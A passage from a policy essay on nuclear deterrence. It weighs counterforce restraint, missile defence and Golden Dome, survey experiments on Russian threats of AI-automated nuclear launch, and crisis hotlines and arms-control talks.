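The mildest form of restraint would be to keep the weapons but drop plans to use them pre-emptively against an enemy's nuclear forces. In *Proportionate Deterrence*, Perkovich and Vaddi (2021) recommend this toward Russia and China. They would aim American nuclear weapons at whatever was necessary to stop those countries from winning a regional war or escaping unacceptable damage in a general one. They doubt that a no-first-use pledge would achieve much by itself, since Russia and China would not rely on it while the forces that worried them remained.

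Perkovich and Vaddi would also remove the need for the president to launch silo-based missiles within minutes of a warning. Under "decide under attack", which they take from the retired admiral James Winnefeld, the president would send launch orders with a built-in delay and could cancel them if the alarm proved false. This looks similar to the original plan for Perimeter, which Soviet planners rejected because they feared they could not stop it. Perkovich and Vaddi accept that a president might not survive to cancel the order, but note that an immediate launch could not be cancelled at all.

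*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley 2018) goes much further. Its "deterrence-only" posture, developed with a research group at Princeton University, rules out attacks on opposing nuclear forces even in retaliation. It would cut the number of targets in American war plans from 905 to 445. Five submarines with 640 warheads would cover those targets, with help from conventional and cyber weapons, and 40 bombers would stand in reserve. The United States would scrap its silo-based missiles. Because targets such as refineries and power plants cannot be moved, a president could wait to see what had happened before ordering retaliation.

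However, leadership facilities would stay on the target list, so the proposal would do more to discourage a rival from launching early than from building a machine to retaliate after its leaders are killed. The remaining warheads would also be accurate, and there would be enough to aim two at each of 320 silos. A cautious Russian planner would still have to consider that the United States could change its mind and target the silos. Scrapping the silo-based missiles would reassure Russia more than changing the target list, because Russia could see that the missiles were gone.

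Restraint would also have to cover conventional war. Press warned in 2019 that the American way of fighting makes attacks on an adversary's nuclear command system more likely, even when Washington is trying to avoid escalation. The same radar may direct air defences and warn of nuclear attack. American commanders could agree in advance not to attack certain command posts and communications links, and accept that this would leave some enemy air defences working. Pilots would face more danger in the first days of the war, so commanders would have reason to resist such limits.

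The United States could also decline to buy satellites and software meant specifically for tracking nuclear launchers, but this would be difficult. The Belfer Center brief argues that the surveillance and precision weapons behind American conventional power are also the basis of a counterforce arsenal. Washington will keep improving both whatever it decides about nuclear targeting, so in Lieber and Press's view restraint would limit American options without preventing an arms race.

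### The case for counterforce

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2023), an American think tank, rejects the claim that counterforce drives arms races, noting that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation programme. It also argues that threatening an enemy's society with a small arsenal would deter less well and force the United States to pay for much larger conventional forces.

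The point about timing is fair, but it does not rule out the influence of older American weapons. The accurate Trident II missile entered service in 1990, and a rival can respond to a threat decades later. NIPP's argument is stronger against the idea that American cuts would automatically bring Russian or Chinese ones than against the narrower claim that a government might loosen its control over launch because it fears a disarming strike.

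Advocates of counterforce also appeal to the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A missile silo is plainly a military target. An electric power plant may be one too, but hospitals and water systems depend on it. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) suggest that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians so that it can avoid a new arms competition with Russia and China. Many people would find targeting civilians abhorrent, even if it allowed a smaller arsenal.

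Blair and colleagues propose not to target civilians as such, but destroying fuel, transport and electricity supplies would kill a great many of them. Counterforce may not do much less harm. Perkovich and Vaddi warn that a large attack on nuclear forces could start enough fires to change the global climate. Press replies that accurate, low-yield weapons exploding in the air can now destroy hardened targets with little or no fallout. If he is right, the law-of-war argument for counterforce has become stronger, but rivals also have more reason to fear that an American president would order such a strike.

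The last argument is that limiting the damage from retaliation would give the United States leverage. A president might stand firmer in a crisis, and allies might trust American promises more. Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but think the effect is small, because even a successful strike on China would leave tens of millions of Americans exposed. The argument is stronger for North Korea. If the United States could expect 0.25 warheads in retaliation instead of 5, Kim would have more reason to believe that it would defend Seoul, but also more reason to launch before the United States struck.

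### Limits on missile defence and their end

Interceptors can make a first strike more threatening, even though they seem less threatening than weapons that destroy missiles on the ground, since they do nothing until someone attacks. If a first strike leaves the enemy with only a few missiles, even a weak defence may stop them. Press describes this as the chance to "mop up" surviving missiles, and he thinks better radars are making it realistic for the first time.

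The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide defences and space-based systems, and limited each country to two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. If neither side could block retaliation, neither would need to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences, and neither would gain much by firing first. The Americans shut their site in North Dakota in 1976 after a few months of operation, while the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow.

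President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. His administration wanted to protect the country from small attacks by states such as North Korea, a threat the treaty was not designed to address. The United States then began placing ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California.

In intercept tests between 1999 and 2023, that system hit its target 12 times out of 21. This is close to the 50% in the worked exchange, but intercepting a missile is much easier in a test than in a war. Lamb and Grego write that no American system has been shown to be able to stop even one missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack, despite more than $500 billion of spending on missile defence over about seven decades. They do not expect the ground-based system to protect reliably against more than a few missiles with simple decoys during the next 15 years.

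Wright (2022) concludes that North Korea will keep some ways to attack South Korea, Japan and the United States that are very likely to succeed, because it can choose the attacks that defences handle worst. He worries most about leaders who overestimate their defences. In the worked example, a president who believed that each interceptor had a 50% chance of stopping a warhead would expect 0.25 warheads to arrive after a successful strike. If the true chance were 20%, the expected number would be 1.6.

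### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against all missile attacks, including those by Russia and China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, has since been given a more modest first stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". That stage is meant to combine existing systems by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed energy.

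Even the United States, with the world's most capable armed forces, fears an attack on its leaders and is spending heavily to defend them. Defending leaders is much safer than automating retaliation, but it requires money and technology that North Korea does not have.

The most contested part of the plan is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributes about 70% of the acquisition cost of its $1.2 trillion version to this layer. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's 7,800 interceptors could engage only 10 targets at once. A missile's engines burn for just a few minutes, and most of the interceptors are over other parts of the world during that time.

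That works out at 780 interceptors for each target, and the number could be higher. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society report that gives at least 1,600 for each solid-fuel missile, because these burn out faster. An adversary could also fire several missiles together from one area. A defence that can engage 10 missiles at once is a serious obstacle to an attacker with 20, but Russia could overwhelm it in one salvo.

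Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside analysts have misunderstood the design. The CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate differs partly in scope. It covers 20 years and prices "one illustrative approach" to Trump's order, not the Pentagon's own plan, as PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) explains. The Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates a cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of orbiting interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

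Progress so far has mostly been in software and components. The first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

Funding is less certain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme has already committed the nearly $25 billion Congress gave it in 2025. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that may never pass, plus about $400 million in ordinary funds. Senate appropriators proposed another $9.4 billion in November and asked for an independent cost estimate. So Congress could still shape the orbiting layer before the Pentagon buys it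 in quantity.

### How Russia has responded

Russia has said for decades that American defences will force it to improve its offensive weapons. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2010 it declared that the New START treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences.

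In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a heavy missile, a hypersonic glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as responses to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The last two are designed to bypass interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the Golden Dome plan deeply destabilising.

Some of this is surely politics, since Russia's weapons industry benefits from an American threat and 44 interceptors could not stop a Russian attack. Even if a first strike left only the 180 or so warheads estimated earlier, and half of the interceptors each destroyed a different warhead, about 158 would still arrive. Russian planners are probably more worried about what Golden Dome could become. According to the CBO's report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strategic consequences depend on how capable an adversary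 believes the system is and how that adversary chooses to respond.

### Why defences lead to more missiles or faster launch

In the worked exchange, a weaker state's leader wants an average of two warheads to reach their targets and expects a first strike to destroy 80% of the country's missiles. If the other side has no missile defences, the leader needs 10 missiles, of which two would survive. If it has 40 interceptors and uses them all, 14 missiles have to survive for two warheads to get through, so the leader needs 70.

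The leader needs 14 missiles if they are fired before the strike arrives, and 70 if the leader waits. Firing early therefore reduces the number needed by 56, compared with 8 before the defences were added. A country will find early launch tempting if it is too poor to build 70 missiles or is still building them.

A state could also put several warheads on each missile. With three on each, an arsenal of 25 missiles would have 5 missiles and 15 warheads left after the strike, which is enough. But a missile with three warheads is also a better target, because the attacker can eliminate all three at once. A state that relies on such missiles has more to lose by waiting to launch, so it may end up with both more warheads and a faster launch plan.

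Interceptors and counterforce together create these pressures. If the leader does not expect a first strike, 14 missiles are enough whether the country fires early or late, so there is no reason to hurry. Because a system like Perimeter can fire only the missiles that survive, interceptors would push a government that fears a first strike toward automatic launch on warning instead.

### What the United States could trade

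The United States could offer Russia a limit of 100 interceptors, the ABM Treaty's old ceiling, and still keep its protection against North Korea, since it has or plans only 64 ground-based interceptors. Russia would have to agree to drop the treaty's ban on nationwide defences. Against 180 surviving Russian warheads, 100 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying a warhead, would still let about 130 through.

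A ban on interceptors in orbit would be worth more to Russia and would be a bigger concession by the United States. Such interceptors circle the Earth, so the United States could not limit them to defending against North Korea. They are also the part of Golden Dome that could multiply fastest if launches became cheaper. But the United States has no working system yet, so it would be giving up the hope of an expensive future one. In return, it could ask for limits on the nuclear torpedo and cruise missile that Russia says it built because of American defences. Each country could check compliance by watching the other's launches and flight tests.

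The United States cannot make North Korea a similar offer at little risk, because any limit on interceptors low enough to reassure Kim would leave American cities noticeably less safe. It would probably do better to keep the interceptors and give up plans for early strikes on his missiles. In the worked example, with interceptors alone, 5 of Kim's 20 warheads are expected to arrive whether he fires early or late. With a strike alone, 4 are expected to arrive if he waits, but all 20 arrive if he fires early.

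That trade could still let 4.75 warheads through, possibly destroying several cities, in a war where the strike would have worked. It also relies on interceptors that have never faced a real attack. If they all failed, 20 warheads would arrive instead of 4. An American president could reasonably refuse that risk without strong evidence that renouncing early strikes would make Kim less likely to fire.

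## An experiment on whether automated threats work

All of these bargains assume that a weaker state would automate launch out of fear. But a government that felt safe might still want automation if it also helped the government get its way in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation gives this advantage by asking members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs) how they would respond to a Russian nuclear threat that a computer would carry out.

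### The scenario

The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty duty to defend. Putin warns that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

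In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version, the system is also switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024, and randomly assigned each person to read one of the two threats. The first survey stated that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They dropped that line from the second survey because a real system might let someone override the computer. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the milder wording to 117 MPs. Because there were so few MPs, each one read both threats, in random order.

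Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck, which measured whether they believed the threat. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for Britain joining the strikes, which measured whether the threat worked. Finally, they answered a question about the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

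### What the public and MPs answered

The table shows how answers changed when a machine controlled the launch instead of Putin.

| Survey | People | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to join the strikes | Expected risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 800 | Up about 12 points | Lower | Up about 13 points |
| Public, 2024 | About 1,060 | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
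| MPs, 2024 | 117 | No clear change | Support down about 9 points | No clear change |

In the first survey, the share of people strongly opposed to joining the strikes rose from 10.9% to 20%. The threat was still far from decisive, since 42% to 47% supported the strikes, depending on the version. If automation did not affect belief in the threat, a gap of 12 points or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a gap of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people, presumably from the second survey.

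The evidence from MPs is weaker. The change of nine percentage points amounts to a net change of about ten people. The published p-value of roughly 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 percentage points, assuming a standard two-sided test. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the average answer moved by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

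That version also compares the nuclear threats with a vaguer one. Respondents first read a warning in which Putin told NATO not to strike but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35% of respondents in the first public survey thought a nuclear attack was more likely than not if NATO struck. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56% did, and support for the strikes fell from 54% to 45%. A Russian leader could therefore get much of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating launch.

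Whether the explicit threat or automation had the larger effect on MPs depends on how support is measured. The explicit threat cut the share of MPs who supported the strikes by about 4 percentage points, and automation cut it by another 9. But on the seven-point scale, the explicit threat had about twice the effect of automation.

Automating the threat also seemed to have few drawbacks for Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to make the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly, but they found no significant effect on any of these. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, already causes most of the shift in opinion.

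### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

On average, MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 38.5% if Putin controlled the launch and 39.1% if a machine did. The survey could detect a rise of about 4 points between the vague warning and the automated threat, so it would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the one among the public. Yet MPs were less willing to fight if a machine controlled the launch.

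Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that someone unsure whether God exists should believe anyway to avoid any chance of eternal punishment. Similarly, an MP unsure what the machine would do might accept the limited harm of backing down over Estonia to avoid a nuclear war, which could do almost unlimited harm.

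The comparison does not quite explain the result. A 38.5% chance of nuclear attack is high enough for Pascal's argument to favour backing down, whoever controls the weapon. Someone who weighs only probabilities should also treat a 39% risk the same way however confident they are in the estimate. The comparison explains the result only if MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Many people do, but the survey did not ask MPs how confident they were in their estimates.

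They also suggest that an MP who wanted to avoid war might find it easier to defend a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday machine than to yet another threat from Putin. The survey did not test this either.

A third possibility is that MPs expected the machine to do more damage. MPs estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon, so two MPs could both answer 39% while imagining very different wars. Putin might stop after one explosion, while a machine might keep firing as NATO aircraft kept flying. Fear of accidents is a less likely explanation, since MPs saw no significant difference in that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have assumed that Russia would test such a system thoroughly before using it.

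### How far the results reach

Survey respondents have less to lose than a cabinet in a real crisis, and they weren't deciding with colleagues, generals and allies in the room. Britain is also only one possible target, and it should be hard to frighten because it has nuclear weapons and leads NATO's multinational force in Estonia. But Russia has a history of nuclear threats and built Perimeter, which makes the scenario easier to believe than it would be if most other countries were making the threat.

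The surveys also removed the biggest obstacle to an automated threat, doubt that the system exists, by telling respondents that it was real. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if automation brings leverage, states will be tempted to claim they have automated systems when they don't. They think a reasonable chance that the system exists could be enough to provide leverage, but respondents never faced that uncertainty. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, a target who thought there was a 40% chance that the system was on would show a change of under 4 points instead of 9.

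Some governments would find it easier to convince others that they had automated nuclear launch. The claim would be more plausible from a ruler who distrusts the army, or who is losing a war and has little left to lose. A public test might help, as might an announcement that would embarrass the leader if it proved false.

The machine in the scenario is used for coercion, so the results provide little evidence about whether a system like Perimeter would protect Kim Jong Un from attack. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that question to future research.

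For a policy of restraint, the main limitation is that the surveys covered only how the targets of a threat would react. Nobody in a weaker state was asked whether to build the system. A leader making that choice would have to accept the risk of an accident whenever the system was on, and might decide that a modest change in British opinion did not justify it. The leader could limit that risk by switching the system on only during a crisis, though false alarms are also most dangerous then.

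Still, the results weaken the view that automation is purely a response to fear. The surveys suggest that it has some coercive benefit in at least one kind of crisis, though they cannot show whether that benefit is as large as the 0.15 points in the earlier worked example. Sparing a leader's life or limiting interceptors would not remove it.

### Experiments on fear and on promises

A series of war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite comes closer to testing the defensive motive. Teams that included military officers, officials and academics each ran a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers told some teams that the enemy could probably disable their nuclear command with a cyberattack. Those teams were generally no more willing to use nuclear weapons, but many planned to pass launch authority to lower commanders or even to machines. One team planned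 to announce that its nuclear sites could retaliate on their own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war, which mixes self-protection with coercion.

These choices appeared in the teams' written plans, and the games were designed mainly to study cyberattacks, so they give no reliable estimate of how often fear leads to automation. But they show people choosing automation for the reason the theory predicts. They also suggest that a promise not to hack an enemy's nuclear command would be hard to keep, since many teams that had a cyberweapon for doing so used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of them also launched a nuclear attack.

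Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. One group knew how much AI its rival used and the other did not. The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and military force, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. With so few players, only a very large difference would have shown up, and the games varied what players knew about the rival's AI in general, not whether a machine controlled its nuclear weapons. CSIS warns that attacks on a rival's sensors and networks could blind the rival and set off a "dead-hand" spiral.

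Experimenters have studied promises less than threats. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a hypothetical dispute with China. They varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past when others met its demands. Respondents were more willing to give way when they believed both China's threat and its promise of restraint if they complied. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable.

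When the United States makes promises to Russia or North Korea, it is in the position China held in the experiment. It will not make itself much weaker to reassure them, so its record matters a great deal, and the 2026 operations against the leaders of Venezuela and Iran damaged that record. However, American survey respondents are a poor substitute for Kim, and their lives did not depend on the promise.

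### Penalties and other responses

Schwartz and Horowitz propose that governments announce that they will penalize, for example with economic sanctions, any state that their intelligence finds building an automated launch system. Such penalties would give states a reason not to automate that the surveys suggest is otherwise missing, since automating the threat did not make the British public any keener to rearm.

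In the worked example, the leader who believes the American pledge but also wants leverage gains 0.25 points from automation and loses 0.2 to accident risk. A penalty as bad for the leader as 0.05 points of attack risk would cancel the advantage. A leader who faces no American restraint gains 0.6 points and loses the same 0.2, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.4, eight times as much. Sanctions and restraint therefore work better together, because restraint removes most of the fear and a fairly small penalty may then outweigh the remaining attraction.

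If the leader expects only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalties have to be four times as large, or 0.2 and 1.6 points. Coercive automation should be easier to punish because the threat works only if the target hears about it, whereas a government that automates out of fear can keep its system secret, as the Soviet Union did.

Washington would also have to define what it was punishing. A rule against automated launch might not cover Perimeter or North Korea's "automatic" strike, since both may leave the launch to officers. Penalising public claims of automation as well as proven systems would discourage bluffing. But Russia and North Korea are already under heavy sanctions, so Washington has less left to threaten them with. And a state that had already automated would have little reason to reverse course unless it trusted Washington to lift the penalties.

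Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend secure retaliatory forces, which they say could make automation less tempting, "at least for defensive purposes". For the United States, that could mean tolerating some Russian or North Korean modernisation that makes weapons harder to destroy without making them quicker to fire. Secure forces are less effective against coercion, since British MPs in the survey became less willing to fight even though Britain has its own nuclear deterrent.

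They also favour a treaty ban and want NATO to use war games to prepare responses to an automated threat. In the 2025 version, they suggested that target states could declare beforehand that they would not back down under nuclear threats. Such a declaration might deter a government from building the machine, but it would be much more dangerous once the machine was on, because NATO would then have committed itself to crossing a line at which a computer was programmed to fire.

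The surveys did not test any of these remedies. They varied who controlled the launch, but they described Russia the same way to every respondent and did not compare announced sanctions, treaties or statements of NATO resolve. A direct test would ask experienced officials to play the leaders of a weaker state, vary the penalties and assurances that state faced, and ask how they wanted its nuclear weapons to be launched.

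## What hotlines, assurances and talks have achieved

A promise or threat can change a leader's plans only if it reaches the leader. In 2026, American officials reportedly tried to phone North Korea and got no answer. Washington and Moscow could still reach each other, but they no longer had a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Talking is the easiest option for the United States because it requires no changes to American missiles, interceptors or war plans. For the same reason, it may do little to calm a government that fears those weapons.

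### How a call could prevent a mistaken launch

A hotline is a direct link between governments for use in a crisis. If Russian sensors reported incoming missiles, Putin could ask the American president about them before deciding whether to fire. While the two were in contact, other sensors might confirm or contradict the alarm. A leader who expects to have this option has less reason to order a launch on warning alone, or to want a machine that can launch faster.

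Leaders would have little time to use a hotline during a suspected attack. By Korobushin's account, Soviet radar could confirm an attack only 14 minutes before impact. If a question and its answer took five minutes each, including translation, they would use up ten of those minutes. If a missile could arrive in less than ten minutes, a call would probably come too late.

The leader would also have to decide whether to believe the answer. Suppose Putin thinks there is a 20% chance that an alarm is real. An innocent American president would deny attacking, but if nine in ten attackers would also deny it, a denial lowers the chance only to about 18%. Evidence that an attacker could rarely produce would lower it much further. Suppose an innocent president could give a checkable explanation 80% of the time, such as a research rocket whose path matches the radar track, and an attacker could do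 so only 10% of the time. That explanation would lower the chance from 20% to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why advance notices and shared sensor data may matter more than a leader's denial.

In the earlier worked example, a hotline makes automation slightly less attractive because only people can use it. F was the extra chance of a false launch from automating. If the yearly chance is 0.2% with people in charge and 0.4% with a machine, F is 0.2 points, as before. If a hotline halves the chance with people in charge to 0.1%, F rises to 0.3 points. That is enough to dissuade the leader who believes an American pledge but still gains 0.25 points from automating.

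Once a machine controls nuclear launch, a hotline call helps only if the link works, someone with authority answers, the system has an off switch, and the order to use it gets through. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met about 41% of the time. In practice, they would tend to hold or fail together. A faulty sensor in peacetime would leave the link working and the leaders alive, while an attack that destroyed Moscow might leave nobody to answer.

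Perimeter checks whether its own link to the Russian leadership is working. The hotline to Washington is a separate circuit, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a message on it would hold the system back. A government is unlikely to want its enemy to have a line to the officers in the bunker, since the enemy could prevent retaliation by sending a forged order to stand down. A state that automates for coercion may also leave out the off switch on purpose, because a threat its leader can still cancel is less frightening.

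### Links that could survive an attack

Hotlines could fail in a war. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, lists physical destruction, cyberattacks and electronic warfare among the dangers in *About CATALINK*, and adds that AI-generated audio and video could further destabilise communications. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) also says that today's crisis links each connect two countries, but an escalating conflict would probably involve more than two nuclear powers.

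The institute's proposed remedy is CATALINK, a text-messaging system for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states that would work alongside existing hotlines. *Last Chance* (2020), the Nautilus Institute's report of a workshop it held with two other organisations, describes a design based on "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible. This would presumably leave fewer parts that could break and fewer places to hide a spying device.

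The Institute for Security and Technology describes a system in which a leader would send a message from a small device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route through a mesh network, which has many relays and doesn't depend on any single one. The network would always be on and use several wavelengths, and the message should arrive within minutes. Governments could inspect the open-source technology for hidden weaknesses before trusting it.

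The Swiss and German governments are supporting the Institute for Security and Technology's work on CATALINK through 2027, and in December 2025 the institute announced a working group on crisis communications. The institute and the European Leadership Network, a think tank, consider CATALINK ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but none has publicly adopted it.

Better engineering would help most in a war already under way, when a message might prevent further launches, but it would not make an unwilling leader answer. Kim might see a Puck as a threat because its transmissions could reveal his location. Officials could keep it some distance from him, but they would need a safe way to reach him, and he would have to trust their account of Washington's message.

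### What Washington and Moscow set up

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June, and it opened in August 1963. It used teleprinters because written text gives translators more time and makes careless phrasing less likely.

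Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union addresses false alarms directly. Each country must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Moscow arguably should have notified Washington in September 1983, when Petrov's equipment indicated that American missiles were coming, but the well-known accounts of that night do not mention a message.

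In September 1987, the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff there exchange routine notices around the clock and leave emergencies to the leaders. Under an agreement of May 1988, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or torpedoes, so Russia does not have to announce tests of the two new weapons it designed to get around American defences.

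A machine could use these notices too, so they can make automating more attractive. Suppose that, in the worked example, they cut the risk of a false launch by 60% whoever is in charge. The risk falls from 0.2% to 0.08% with people in charge and from 0.4% to 0.16% with a machine. F, the difference between the two, shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08 points, so a leader who gains only 0.1 points from automating will now do it. Even then, the 0.16% risk of a false launch is lower than the 0.2% risk with people in charge and no notices, so the notices are still worth having.

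### The warning centre that never opened

A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed the Russian government, but the message did not get to the warning crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists think popular accounts exaggerate the danger, but nobody disputes that the crews were not told.

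Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share missile warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have compared what their sensors showed. The two countries had already tried something similar in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the date change caused computer errors.

The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued about taxes and about who would be liable for accidents during construction, and then relations worsened. A wider notification scheme, which would have covered shorter-range missiles and space rockets, depended on the centre and was never implemented either.

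Shared data would come closest to the checkable explanation in the earlier calculation. A Russian officer who could see that American satellites had detected no launch would have better evidence than a president's denial. But the officer would still have to trust that the Americans had not doctored the data, so Russia would also need its own satellites.

### Which channels still work

The United States broke off a strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The two countries had met three times for the dialogue under Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

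Some of the more technical links survived. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) treats that agreement as still existing. The presidents also have a secure line, though the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November 2024 that it was not in use. Putin and Trump have since met in person, so the lack of use may mean little.

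The United States and Russia agreed on 5 February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, to resume high-level military dialogue, according to Al-Monitor's *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). New START expired the same day.

### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each under its counting rules. *After New START* (2026) argues that the treaty's inspections and notifications mattered as much as its limits, because they let each side confirm what the other had declared and made routine military movements less puzzling. Russia withdrew from the inspections in 2023, but American officials reported that it stayed below the limits until the treaty ended.

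In September 2025, the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but the treaty expired without an American response, according to Liang's (2026) *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 17 February 2026, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no informal agreement between the two countries to keep to the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

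The expiry of New START could make automating nuclear launch more tempting for Russia because the United States can now put more warheads on missiles it already has. Russian planners used to know the maximum number of American warheads that might be aimed at their silos and command posts. Now they have to estimate that number, and they will probably estimate high.

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, proposes that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The United States would keep every weapon it has deployed and give up only the option of adding warheads quickly. Critics could object that this option is its main hedge against China's growing arsenal. Without inspections, Russia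 could not be sure how many warheads each American missile carried.

### The talks of October and November 2026

Officials from the same five countries have met from time to time since 2010 in the P5 process. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), citing unnamed diplomats, reports that they met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 to explain their nuclear doctrines and forces to one another. None of the governments has published an outcome. The five heads of state have never met in this format, and North Korea is not a member. Russia could use the talks to explain whether Perimeter always leaves the last step to officers, but there is no public sign that it has.

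On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. In a joint declaration, they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration listed no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks, although The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals.

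The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well, though he allowed that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three foreign ministries would continue work on the subjects discussed in Shenzhen (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026). These statements could both be true if the ministries exchange views without opening negotiations. By early December, no date for a first meeting had been announced.

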